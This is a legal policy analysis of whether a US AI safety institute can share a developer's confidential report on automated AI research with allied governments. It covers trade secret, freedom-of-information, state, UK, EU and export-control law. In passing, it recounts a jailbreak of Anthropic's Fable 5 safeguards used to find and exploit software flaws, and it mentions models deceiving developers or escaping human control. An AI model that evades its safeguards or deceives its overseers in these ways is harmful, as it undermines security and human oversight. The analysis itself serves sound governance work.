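The FDA can share information on the public health ground without the company's consent, and the regulation does not require it to warn the company. American officials would need a comparable provision before they could safely share Calder's report against its wishes, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose company secrets without legal authority.

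The same regulation gives more protection to trade secrets about manufacturing methods, which the FDA may not share with foreign officials without the company's express written authorisation. The one exception is for a visiting scientist, who may see them if the joint work requires it. The scientist must sign a confidentiality commitment and have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry, and the FDA must keep physical control of the information. In 2012 Congress also let the FDA share some drug trade secrets, mainly those from inspections and investigations, with foreign governments that the FDA has certified as able to protect them.

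These distinctions fit Calder's report fairly well. The fifteen pages resemble safety data, which the FDA could share without consent for a good public reason. The annex on the training method resembles a manufacturing process, which would normally not be shared unless Calder agreed. If UK AISI badly needed to understand the annex, one of its analysts could read it in CAISI's office without taking a copy.

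The FDA is also more cautious about groups of countries. According to an FDA page on its disclosure rules, it may give confidential commercial information to international organisations only if the company that submitted it consents. On that model, CAISI could decide for itself whether to send a report to UK AISI but would need Calder's consent to give it to an international AI body.

When two large companies merge, competition authorities in several countries may investigate at the same time. American law keeps the companies' filings confidential, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission generally need a waiver before they can show them to a foreign authority. In 2013 the two agencies published a model waiver, in which a company names the foreign authority and the transaction and agrees that the agencies may discuss and exchange its confidential information with that authority.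 The waiver does not allow the agencies to make the information public or share it with anyone else, and companies commonly exclude legally privileged documents.

One signature can thus cover documents the company has not yet written, as long as they belong to the same investigation. The authorities can compare evidence without asking permission to share each document. If the company refuses, the authorities can still discuss their own thinking, such as how they define the market or when they expect to decide, provided they do not reveal the company's confidential information.

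Waivers are voluntary, but merging companies have good reasons to sign them. They need approval from both authorities, and they don't want one to demand the sale of a factory that the other wants them to keep. Calder isn't waiting for anything from UK AISI, so it has less to gain. It might still sign if a waiver spared it from preparing a separate report for the UK government, or if the alternative was a law that took the decision away from it.

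A middle option between giving the developer a veto and giving it no say is to notify it and let it object. Under a 1987 executive order, when someone requests documents containing a company's confidential commercial information from a US agency, the agency must usually tell the company and give it a reasonable time to object. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing before it releases anything, and the company can go to court. This procedure governs release to the public, which is much riskier than sharing with an ally that promises secrecy, but it would also suit a report that is important but not urgent. For example, Calder might point out that page nine reveals its next release date, and CAISI could remove the date and send the rest.

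A company could delay a report for months by objecting to everything and then suing, so the rule needs a short deadline and an exception for emergencies. Requiring consent for each report has a similar weakness, because Calder could delay a report by not replying. Advance consent might cover the wrong categories. If Calder had signed a waiver in 2024, it would probably have covered dangerous capabilities and security incidents, but might easily have left out automated research.

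### Candour and the risk of withdrawal

The usual argument for keeping the developer's veto is that companies would tell governments less if they could not control where the information goes. Thurnherr makes this point about the AI institutes, and the US task force's November advice to limit liability rests on a similar belief.

Aviation offers some support. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration started a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes and near-misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, and the following year NASA, which had no such power, began receiving the reports instead. The scheme, which still runs, suggests that people are more candid with a recipient that cannot punish them. But it involves individual pilots and a domestic agency, so it is weak evidence of whether a company minds an allied government reading its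 report.

AI companies have also shared sensitive information when they controlled the terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have used their 2025 agreement to exchange vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property. The Forum gives no figures, and nobody can compare these exchanges with what the same companies would have shared under a legal duty.

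The FDA, however, has been able to share confidential data abroad without consent for decades, and drug makers still send it enormous files. They cannot sell a drug in America otherwise, and hiding safety data from the FDA can be a crime. The threat to candour is therefore probably greatest for voluntary reports such as Calder's. But even if Congress required the report and penalised omissions, Calder's lawyers would choose their words more carefully, and officials would find it hard to punish a report for being vague.

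Critics of the veto can argue that voluntary cooperation may fail exactly when a government needs it, because a developer has most to hide when its research has suddenly accelerated or a model has done something alarming. Two events in 2026 offer some support for this. Most European agencies went without Mythos Preview in the month when they were most worried about it. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, about five weeks after the institute had published its incident report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes, however, that the company gave no reason and did not connect the two.

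These cases are about access to models, and a company that delays a test might still have been willing to send a report. They also don't show that a legal duty would have worked better. As far as is publicly known, the Commission did not need to use its new powers to get Mythos 5 for ENISA, so there is no example yet of a foreign regulator forcing an unwilling developer to hand over an American model or a report about one.

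Sometimes the government is unwilling to share, rather than the developer. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic that same month to keep their new models from UK AISI, the companies may have been happy to share them. A law removing their right to refuse CAISI would have made no difference, because the government that would have had to do the sharing was the one that objected.

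## Confidentiality and trade secret law

The White House will not object to every transfer. Suppose a CAISI official wants to send Calder's report to UK AISI and has no orders against doing so, but Calder has not given permission. The official then needs to know whether American law allows the transfer and whether British law can keep the report secret once it arrives.

### The Trade Secrets Act

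Section 1905 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which lawyers call the Trade Secrets Act, applies to officers and employees of every federal department and agency, and to a few others, such as private-sector staff assigned to an agency. It makes it a crime for them to disclose certain business information that they received through their work "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must also lose their jobs.

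The Act covers disclosure "in any manner", which includes a confidential email to a trusted ally as well as a press release. The U.S. Code (2015) lists a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and "style of work" among the protected subjects. Calder's fifteen pages describe its operations and, almost literally, its style of work. The annex describes its training method, which is a process and very likely a trade secret. Prosecutions under the Act are rare, but few civil servants would rely on that to send a company's secrets abroad.

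The Act doesn't bind Calder, so Calder can send its own report to London without breaching the Act, though export law may restrict this. The Act also doesn't cover what foreign recipients do with the report. A British official who later showed it to Canada might break a promise or a British law, but wouldn't breach the Act.

CAISI would probably have less trouble giving the report to the NSA. In *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, the Justice Department concluded that a confidentiality clause in an export statute barred only release to the public, so the Commerce Department could give the information to federal law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The opinion concerned a different statute and recipients inside the US government, so it provides little guidance on sharing the report with the British government.

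### What counts as authorisation

The leading case on "authorized by law" is the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*. As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to give the government information about its workforce, and it sued to stop officials from releasing that information. The government argued that Labor Department regulations authorised the release. The Court accepted that a regulation can count as law for this purpose, but only if Congress has given the agency power to make rules about disclosure and the agency has followed the proper procedure, which usually includes public comment. The Labor Department's regulations met neither condition.

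The 2024 memorandum between the American and British institutes would fail more clearly because it defers to national law, and an internal CAISI policy would do no better.

A statute that names foreign officials as permitted recipients would be enough, and Congress has written such provisions for drug and banking regulators. NIST's lawyers could try to rely on its general authority to cooperate with others, including internationally, on standards and measurement, but a court might well find that authority too vague to cover a company's secrets. The president could order the transfer and claim constitutional power over foreign affairs, but the Court in *Chrysler* looked for authority from Congress, so a junior official would be taking a risk by relying on that claim.

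The NSA is probably better placed than CAISI to share a warning with GCHQ, because Congress has given the Director of National Intelligence a role in managing relations with foreign intelligence services, and an official could argue that the sharing falls within that role. The Americans haven't said publicly what legal basis they used when they told Britain's NCSC about the cryptographic weaknesses.

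The form of CAISI's agreement with Calder could add another obstacle. NIST often works with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, and used them for the consortium it set up alongside the original AI safety institute. A separate statute forbids disclosing confidential commercial information that a company supplies under such an agreement, and it does not repeat the exception for disclosures "authorized by law". It is unclear whether this statute applies to CAISI's agreements with the developers, which are unpublished.

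Calder's permission would solve most of these problems. The Trade Secrets Act doesn't mention consent, but agencies routinely treat a company's written permission as sufficient, and the waivers that companies sign in merger reviews depend on that practice. An official who is unsure of the law therefore has a strong reason to ask Calder, even if a good lawyer could argue for sharing the report without permission.

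The official might instead send only the one-sentence finding, without Calder's name. This is safer, but it may still count as revealing one company's operations. CAISI could more safely share its own forecast of research automation, if the forecast drew on several developers and on public sources and left out anything a reader could trace to a single developer.

If officials went ahead, Calder could not sue them under the Trade Secrets Act itself. *Chrysler* held that the Act gives companies no right to sue, but that they can ask a court to stop an agency from disclosing information unlawfully. Calder would have to learn of the planned disclosure in time to do this. The 1987 executive order on warning companies covers only requests from the public, so it does not require CAISI to tell Calder about an email to London.

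Calder might also claim compensation afterwards. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. The government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had received under an explicit statutory promise of secrecy. It owed nothing for data Monsanto submitted after Congress openly allowed disclosure. The Court did not regard the Trade Secrets Act alone as a promise of secrecy to companies.

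Calder would find it harder to show a loss if UK AISI kept the report secret. But the case suggests that Congress should settle the rules on foreign sharing before companies start sending reports. If officials first promise secrecy and Congress later authorizes sharing, the reports submitted under that promise will be the hardest to share.

### Requests under the American Freedom of Information Act

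The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs what agencies must give members of the public, and does not stop officials from sharing documents with allies. A journalist could, for example, use it to request everything CAISI has sent to the British government. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone else.

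For decades, most courts treated information that companies had to submit to the government as confidential only if its release would probably impair the government's ability to collect such information or cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for the amount each store received from food stamps. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required.

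Calder's report should easily meet this test if CAISI promises in writing to keep it confidential. But the ruling also makes the CAISI official's task harder if a 1987 federal appeals court decision is still right. That decision held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything within Exemption 4, so a broader definition of confidential information also broadens what officials may not send abroad without authorisation.

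Giving the report to Britain in confidence would probably not weaken a later claim to withhold it. Courts generally treat an exemption as lost when the same information is already public, and a report that Britain holds in confidence is not public. Under the *Argus Leader* test, courts also consider how the owner treats the information. If CAISI shared the report without Calder's permission, Calder could still show that it had kept the report private. If Calder agreed to the transfer on written terms of secrecy, it would be acting much as companies do when they show confidential documents to a bank or an auditor.

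The argument would be weaker if Calder sent copies to several governments without conditions, because a requester could then question whether the company really treats the report as private. No leading decision seems to settle how this test applies to an AI developer's report shared with an ally, so CAISI should get the British promise in writing before it sends anything. An FDA regulation provides that sharing a non-public document with a foreign regulator does not oblige the agency to release it to everyone else.

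CAISI's own comments on the report, such as a frank covering note to UK AISI, might be easier for requesters to obtain than the report itself. Exemption 5 protects officials' internal deliberations, but only in memoranda within or between agencies. In *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017), another federal appeals court held that the exemption did not cover requests for help that the FBI had sent to foreign governments, because those governments were not agencies. Officials could still rely on other exemptions, such as the one for classified information, and Exemption 4 should protect any parts of the note that repeat Calder's secrets.

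### State reporting laws

States also receive development reports, and their laws specify who else may see them more clearly than the federal incident duty does. Under California's SB 53, large developers must normally report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the state attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, a list that does not include foreign governments.

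Incident reports can be short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the codified text, they must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and must indicate whether the event involved internal use of a model. An ally would learn that something had gone wrong but might not learn enough to understand why.

Another part of SB 53 comes closer to covering Calder's report. According to the California Legislature, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If Calder's safety staff had assessed whether its research models might escape human control, for example, Calder would have to summarise that assessment, but it would not have to hand over the fifteen pages or report the share of research that its models do. The office must set up a confidential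 channel for these summaries and limit access to staff who need to know.

The law lets Californian officials pass on incident reports and certain reports from employees, but this power does not mention internal-use summaries. Officials may therefore hold information that would interest the British government more than most incident reports would, without clear authority to send it even to the US federal government. They could argue that the law does not expressly forbid sharing it, but the law's instruction to restrict access makes that argument weak.

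California could send incident reports to a federal agency, which could then send them to Britain. The Trade Secrets Act would still apply to the federal official, so these reports would be no easier to share than ones Calder had sent to Washington directly. SB 53 also exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law, which keeps them from journalists but gives allies no right to see them.

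New York's law is similar to California's in many respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes separate channels for reporting critical safety incidents and internal-use risks, and lists the same four items for an incident report as California's law.

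The New York office can also transmit reports to other bodies. Under the text given in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office "may consider, at its discretion" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cyber security or national security. California gives its officials less choice over whether to weigh them. New York's permitted recipients are probably domestic, like California's, because New York took so much from California's law, but an ally hoping to use the New York law would need to check the final list.

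The office might be able to clarify the position through its rules, but it could not give itself a power the Act does not grant. The idea would at least be familiar to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York branches of foreign banks and already deals with their home regulators.

Both states' reporting laws also provide for annual public reports of anonymised, aggregated incident information. New York's first is due from January 2028. An ally could read these reports, but they would arrive late and would not identify the company whose model had failed. Illinois has enacted a third state law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. An ally that tried to collect reports state by state would have to follow several sets of rules, and the federal government might object to states running their own exchanges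 with foreign governments.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could create a federal gateway, but the sponsors of the three main AI bills have given no public sign yet that they plan to. All three bills were still proposals on 4 December 2026.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan and other co-sponsors in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

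The July version of FRONTIER would protect confidential information but leave sharing with foreign governments to other laws. PolicyRisk reports that it would create a confidential way to report critical safety incidents. It would exempt independent assessors' reports on developers, and the supporting material, from FOIA. Developers could keep sensitive passages from the public while giving the regulator unredacted copies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), state attorneys general could also opt in to receive certain reports by secure transmission.

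Its drafters included a clause that allows reports to be shared with officials outside the federal government, with conditions on how they are sent. They could write a similar clause for named foreign institutes. Without one, an agency could receive far more information about AI companies and still need other legal authority to send it abroad.

The July definition of a critical safety incident, like the October reporting duty, would leave out Calder's main finding. The definition covers theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An independent assessor might still discuss the finding when reviewing how the company handles risk.

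MONITOR and SAFE could bring in more of this information. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, MONITOR would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the developer a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. SAFE would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight", which could in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A report like Calder's might then become a routine part of compliance.

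Neither their comparison of the bills nor the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions sharing reports with foreign governments. This is weak evidence about the bills' full terms, because a press release can easily omit a line in a confidentiality clause. SAFE's sponsors still have time to add a provision on such sharing. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next.

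### What Britain can keep secret

If the report does reach UK AISI, it becomes subject to another freedom of information law, the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. UK AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request its documents, and it normally has 20 working days to reply. A contract promising Calder total secrecy would not override the Act, but several exemptions are available, depending partly on who sent the report.

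Section 27 protects confidential information that Britain has obtained from another state, including from a government body such as CAISI. Information is confidential if the terms of the transfer require secrecy or if the other state could reasonably expect it. A sentence in CAISI's covering letter requiring secrecy would therefore help. Even then, the institute must decide whether the public interest in withholding the report outweighs the public interest in releasing it. It could reasonably argue that the United States would stop sending reports if Britain published this one.

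If Calder sends the report directly, the institute would look first to section 41, which covers information from any other person if publishing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. Section 41 has no separate public interest test, but a court can excuse a breach of confidence when the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. A requester would have a better argument if the report revealed a serious danger that Calder was hiding. Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, subject to a public interest test. The institute could also use both exemptions for a report that came through CAISI.

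The intelligence route offers the strongest protection. GCHQ, including the NCSC, is outside the Freedom of Information Act. If GCHQ passes a report to UK AISI, section 23 gives the institute an absolute exemption for information it received directly or indirectly from GCHQ. This may reassure Calder less once it considers who else in Britain might need to read the report.

Criminal protection also depends on the route. Under section 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a British official who makes a damaging disclosure, without lawful authority, of confidential information from another state can be imprisoned for up to two years. This offence would cover a report from CAISI, but not the same report if it came only from Calder. Other offences might still apply to a leak, and Calder could sue for breach of confidence.

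### The European Union's terms

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and national security interests. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

This would matter if Calder sold its models in Europe and gave the Commission a report similar to the one it gave CAISI. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and EU member states may exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU where necessary. The article does not require the company's consent, but they must follow any relevant international and trade agreements and must already have a confidentiality arrangement with the other country that guarantees adequate protection.

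The Commission therefore has a kind of legal gateway that CAISI apparently lacks. It may still not cover UK AISI, which is a research organisation and not obviously a "regulatory authority". The Commission might have to deal with a British regulator instead, or interpret the term broadly. Neither Britain nor the United States appears to have announced an arrangement under this provision.

US law would determine whether the US government could send a report to the EU. Article 78 of the AI Act might reassure US officials that the report would stay confidential once it arrived, provided that the Commission received it as part of its work under the Act. A report that Commission officials received informally, such as through the network of AI institutes, might not have the same protection. The EU's rules on public access to documents have exceptions for commercial interests and international relations,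 but officials would have to decide whether those exceptions applied to each request.

### Demands from courts, parliaments and regulators

Even if a report is exempt from freedom of information law, a British court can order the government to disclose it if it matters to a case. A minister can claim public interest immunity, which lets the court keep the report out of the proceedings if disclosure would do too much harm, but the judge makes the final decision.

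The case of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay, shows how court-ordered disclosure can strain an alliance. In February 2010, the Court of Appeal ordered ministers to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American intelligence had told Britain about Mohamed's treatment. The foreign secretary had argued that the United States might share less intelligence if they were published. The judges could order publication without ignoring the ordinary rule that the originator controls its information, because an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament nevertheless passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, partly to reassure allies. The Act allows closed hearings and limits some orders to disclose sensitive intelligence.

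Calder's report would get all of those protections only if it contained intelligence or its disclosure would damage national security. In an ordinary commercial case, a judge would be more likely to restrict who could read the report, as judges often do with trade secrets.

Parliament is less predictable because it can act without a court. In November 2018, a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation used its power to demand papers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American software executive visiting London. A Californian court had sealed the documents, but the committee published many of them a few weeks later. That winter, the Commons also held ministers in contempt for withholding the full legal advice on Brexit, and the government released it the next day.

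Neither episode involved a report from an allied government, and MPs would usually accept a private briefing if ministers explained the harm publication would do. But UK AISI could not guarantee to Calder that Parliament would never see the report. It could promise to oppose publication, ask MPs to read the report in private, and warn CAISI and Calder as soon as anyone demanded it.

A regulator would usually find it simpler to ask Calder directly. If the Commission wanted to know about automated research at a company whose models it regulates, it could use its own powers to request information, whatever UK AISI had promised. British regulators with power over the company could do the same. Calder couldn't refuse just because it had already given UK AISI the same facts in confidence. But Calder can reasonably ask UK AISI not to give regulators the report voluntarily without first checking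 the terms under which it was shared.

### The legal obstacles and the effect of consent

The table assumes that Calder's consent is in writing and names the recipient. Export controls or classification could still block a transfer that satisfies all of these laws.

| Law | What it blocks | Gateway to an allied government | Does Calder's consent remove the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Unauthorised disclosure by US officials | None specific to AI reports; needs a statute or a valid regulation | Yes, in practice |
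| US FOIA, Exemption 4 | Nothing between governments; it lets agencies refuse public requests | Not needed | No obstacle to remove; consent on confidential terms should leave the exemption intact |
| California's SB 53, incident reports | Public access; the list of recipients is domestic | None direct; the federal government may receive them | Calder can send its own copy |
| California's SB 53, internal-use summaries | Public access and wide circulation among officials | None stated | Calder can send its own copy |
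| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public access | Probably none | Calder can send its own copy |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Nothing yet | None in their public descriptions | Not applicable until one becomes law |
| UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 | Nothing between governments; exemptions limit public access | Not needed | No obstacle to remove; Calder's objection to publication would help but not decide the matter |
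| UK Official Secrets Act 1989, section 3 | Damaging leaks of confidential information from another state | Disclosure with lawful authority | Not by itself; officials still need authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Disclosure of confidential information by those applying the Act | Non-EU regulators with a suitable confidentiality arrangement | Probably, for Calder's own secrets |

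## US export controls and the request to test in America first

With Calder's written consent, CAISI could send the report to UK AISI without breaching the Trade Secrets Act. But consent doesn't affect export law, which also restricts what Calder itself may send abroad. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Three months later, the White House asked developers to keep new models from British testers, apparently without using any legal power. Both disputes were over access to models, but the June order still matters for written reports because export law applies more readily to a document than to a conversation with a chatbot.

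### Exports, deemed exports and "is informed" letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing method. Emailing a blueprint to London is therefore an export, just like shipping a machine there. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A company can send most items to Britain without a licence.

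A company can also make an export without sending anything out of the country. If Calder gives controlled technology or source code to a British engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to Britain, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply if the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. There is a deemed export only if Calder "releases" the technology or code to the engineer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to it is not a release.

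Commerce usually adds controls by publishing a rule, which takes time. BIS can avoid this delay by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which binds that company immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025.

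### The letters of June 2026

Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic gave the US government a preview before releasing it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them.

On Friday, 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreign persons in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. There was no general exception for allies, so British officials needed a licence just as Russian officials did. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

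Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not cover Fable 5. Anthropic said the organisations that could now use Mythos 5 were American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so there is no sign that UK AISI or any other allied body benefited.

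On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments that Anthropic had made in return: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

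The settlement may affect development reports more than the ban did. Anthropic promised to share information about jailbreaks quickly with the US government and to provide computing power for joint research. These promises should give Washington more information, but public accounts of them do not mention sharing any of it with allies. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The exact terms of those commitments are not public.

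### The argument over Commerce's powers

Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

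The military-intelligence ground is an odd basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign spies might well want models with these hacking abilities, but notes that Commerce had never used the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The requirement covered even a Canadian dentist using Fable 5 to write letters to patients. The emerging-technology ground suits Commerce better because it has no list of countries, and the statute mentions informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies only to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment, and it is unclear whether Commerce had done this for either model.

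Critics also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that members did not think BIS already had this power, although legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt.

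Commerce's defenders have two possible replies. The first is that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule does not cover that version. If that laborious method doesn't make access a release, distillation probably doesn't either.

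The other reply, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that an answer could itself count as technology if it contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. This seems the better argument, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers more easily than blocking all answers. To defend the whole ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate dangerous answers from safe ones.

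The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. More than 80 cyber security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The Harvard essay is more sceptical of that authority, and its case on remote access looks strong.

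No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, writes that the company relied on Anthropic's models and had Canadian developers working from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

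Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Commerce therefore has no ruling against it and could send a similar letter to another developer. Such a letter would be difficult to challenge in court, because the 2018 Act excludes most of the usual grounds for suing an agency. A company would generally have to show that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or breached the Constitution. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may work better than suing. Anthropic was offline for 18 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly.

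### When a written report counts as technology

Another company could use Calder's annex on its training method to develop a model, so the annex probably counts as technology. Emailing the document to London is plainly an export, so the best objection to the June letter, that remote access is not an export, would not help Calder.

The rest of the report is less likely to count. The finding that models do most of Calder's research wouldn't teach a competitor how to build anything, though it might alarm them. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to different parts of the report and to one imaginary addition.

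| Part of the report | Does it count as technology? | Does Calder need a licence to send it to UK AISI? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that models do most of the research | Probably not | No |
| Fifteen pages on how the research works | Mostly not, though detailed technical passages might | Probably not |
| Annex on the training method | Probably | Probably not at present, but Commerce could require one by letter |
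| Instructions for attacking computers (an imaginary addition) | Yes, if they help to develop certain hacking tools | Possibly, unless an exclusion or exception applies |

Calder probably doesn't need a licence for the annex now because Commerce does not appear to have put AI training methods on its control list. Even model weights, the clearest example of controlled technology in AI, have no working control of their own. The Biden administration added some of them to the list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced four months later that it would drop the rule. Calder's lawyers would still have to check the annex for anything already on the list, such as details of advanced chips.

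Instructions for a cyberattack need more care because BIS has controlled some hacking technology since 2022. Its rules allow people to report vulnerabilities to those responsible for fixing them or coordinating the repairs. Britain's NCSC would fit that description more easily than UK AISI, so it might matter which of them Calder wrote to.

If Calder did need a licence, it could try to use an exception for cooperating governments, which include Britain and most other close allies. The exception lets a company send many controlled items to an agency of such a government for official use in its territory. UK AISI should qualify because it is part of a government department, although the exception excludes some sensitive items. It would probably not help Calder with a letter like the one in June. The military-intelligence regulation does not appear to let companies use the exception, and Commerce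 could word a new letter to rule it out anyway.

Different rules apply if the US government sends the annex. American agencies have an exception for carrying out programmes with foreign governments, and an "is informed" letter to Calder would not bind CAISI. But the exception covers only programmes that the law authorises, so CAISI's lawyers would face much the same question as they did under the Trade Secrets Act. CAISI and BIS also belong to the same department, so it seems very unlikely that CAISI would export a document that BIS had just stopped Calder from sending.

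Export controls are therefore mainly a problem for Calder, as the Trade Secrets Act is for CAISI. If both want a transfer, they could use whichever route is easier, but the US government can block either route if it is determined to.

Showing the annex to a foreign analyst in America instead of sending a copy abroad would not avoid export law. If Calder let a visiting British analyst study it in California, this would probably be a release to a foreign person and so a deemed export. If Commerce had required a licence, Calder would still need it for the visit.

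US export law can also apply to a controlled document after it reaches London. Passing the annex to Canada would be a re-export, and UK AISI might need American permission to do it. It might also need permission to show the annex to its own staff from third countries. UK AISI would therefore want any licence to cover its foreign researchers and the British agencies it expected to share the document with.

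### The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release. The NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

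Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Suppose Calder gives US agencies a new model on 1 March, gives it to trusted partners on 31 March, and plans a public release on 7 April. If UK AISI is one of the partners, it has a week to test the model before the public release; otherwise, it may not get the model until 7 April.

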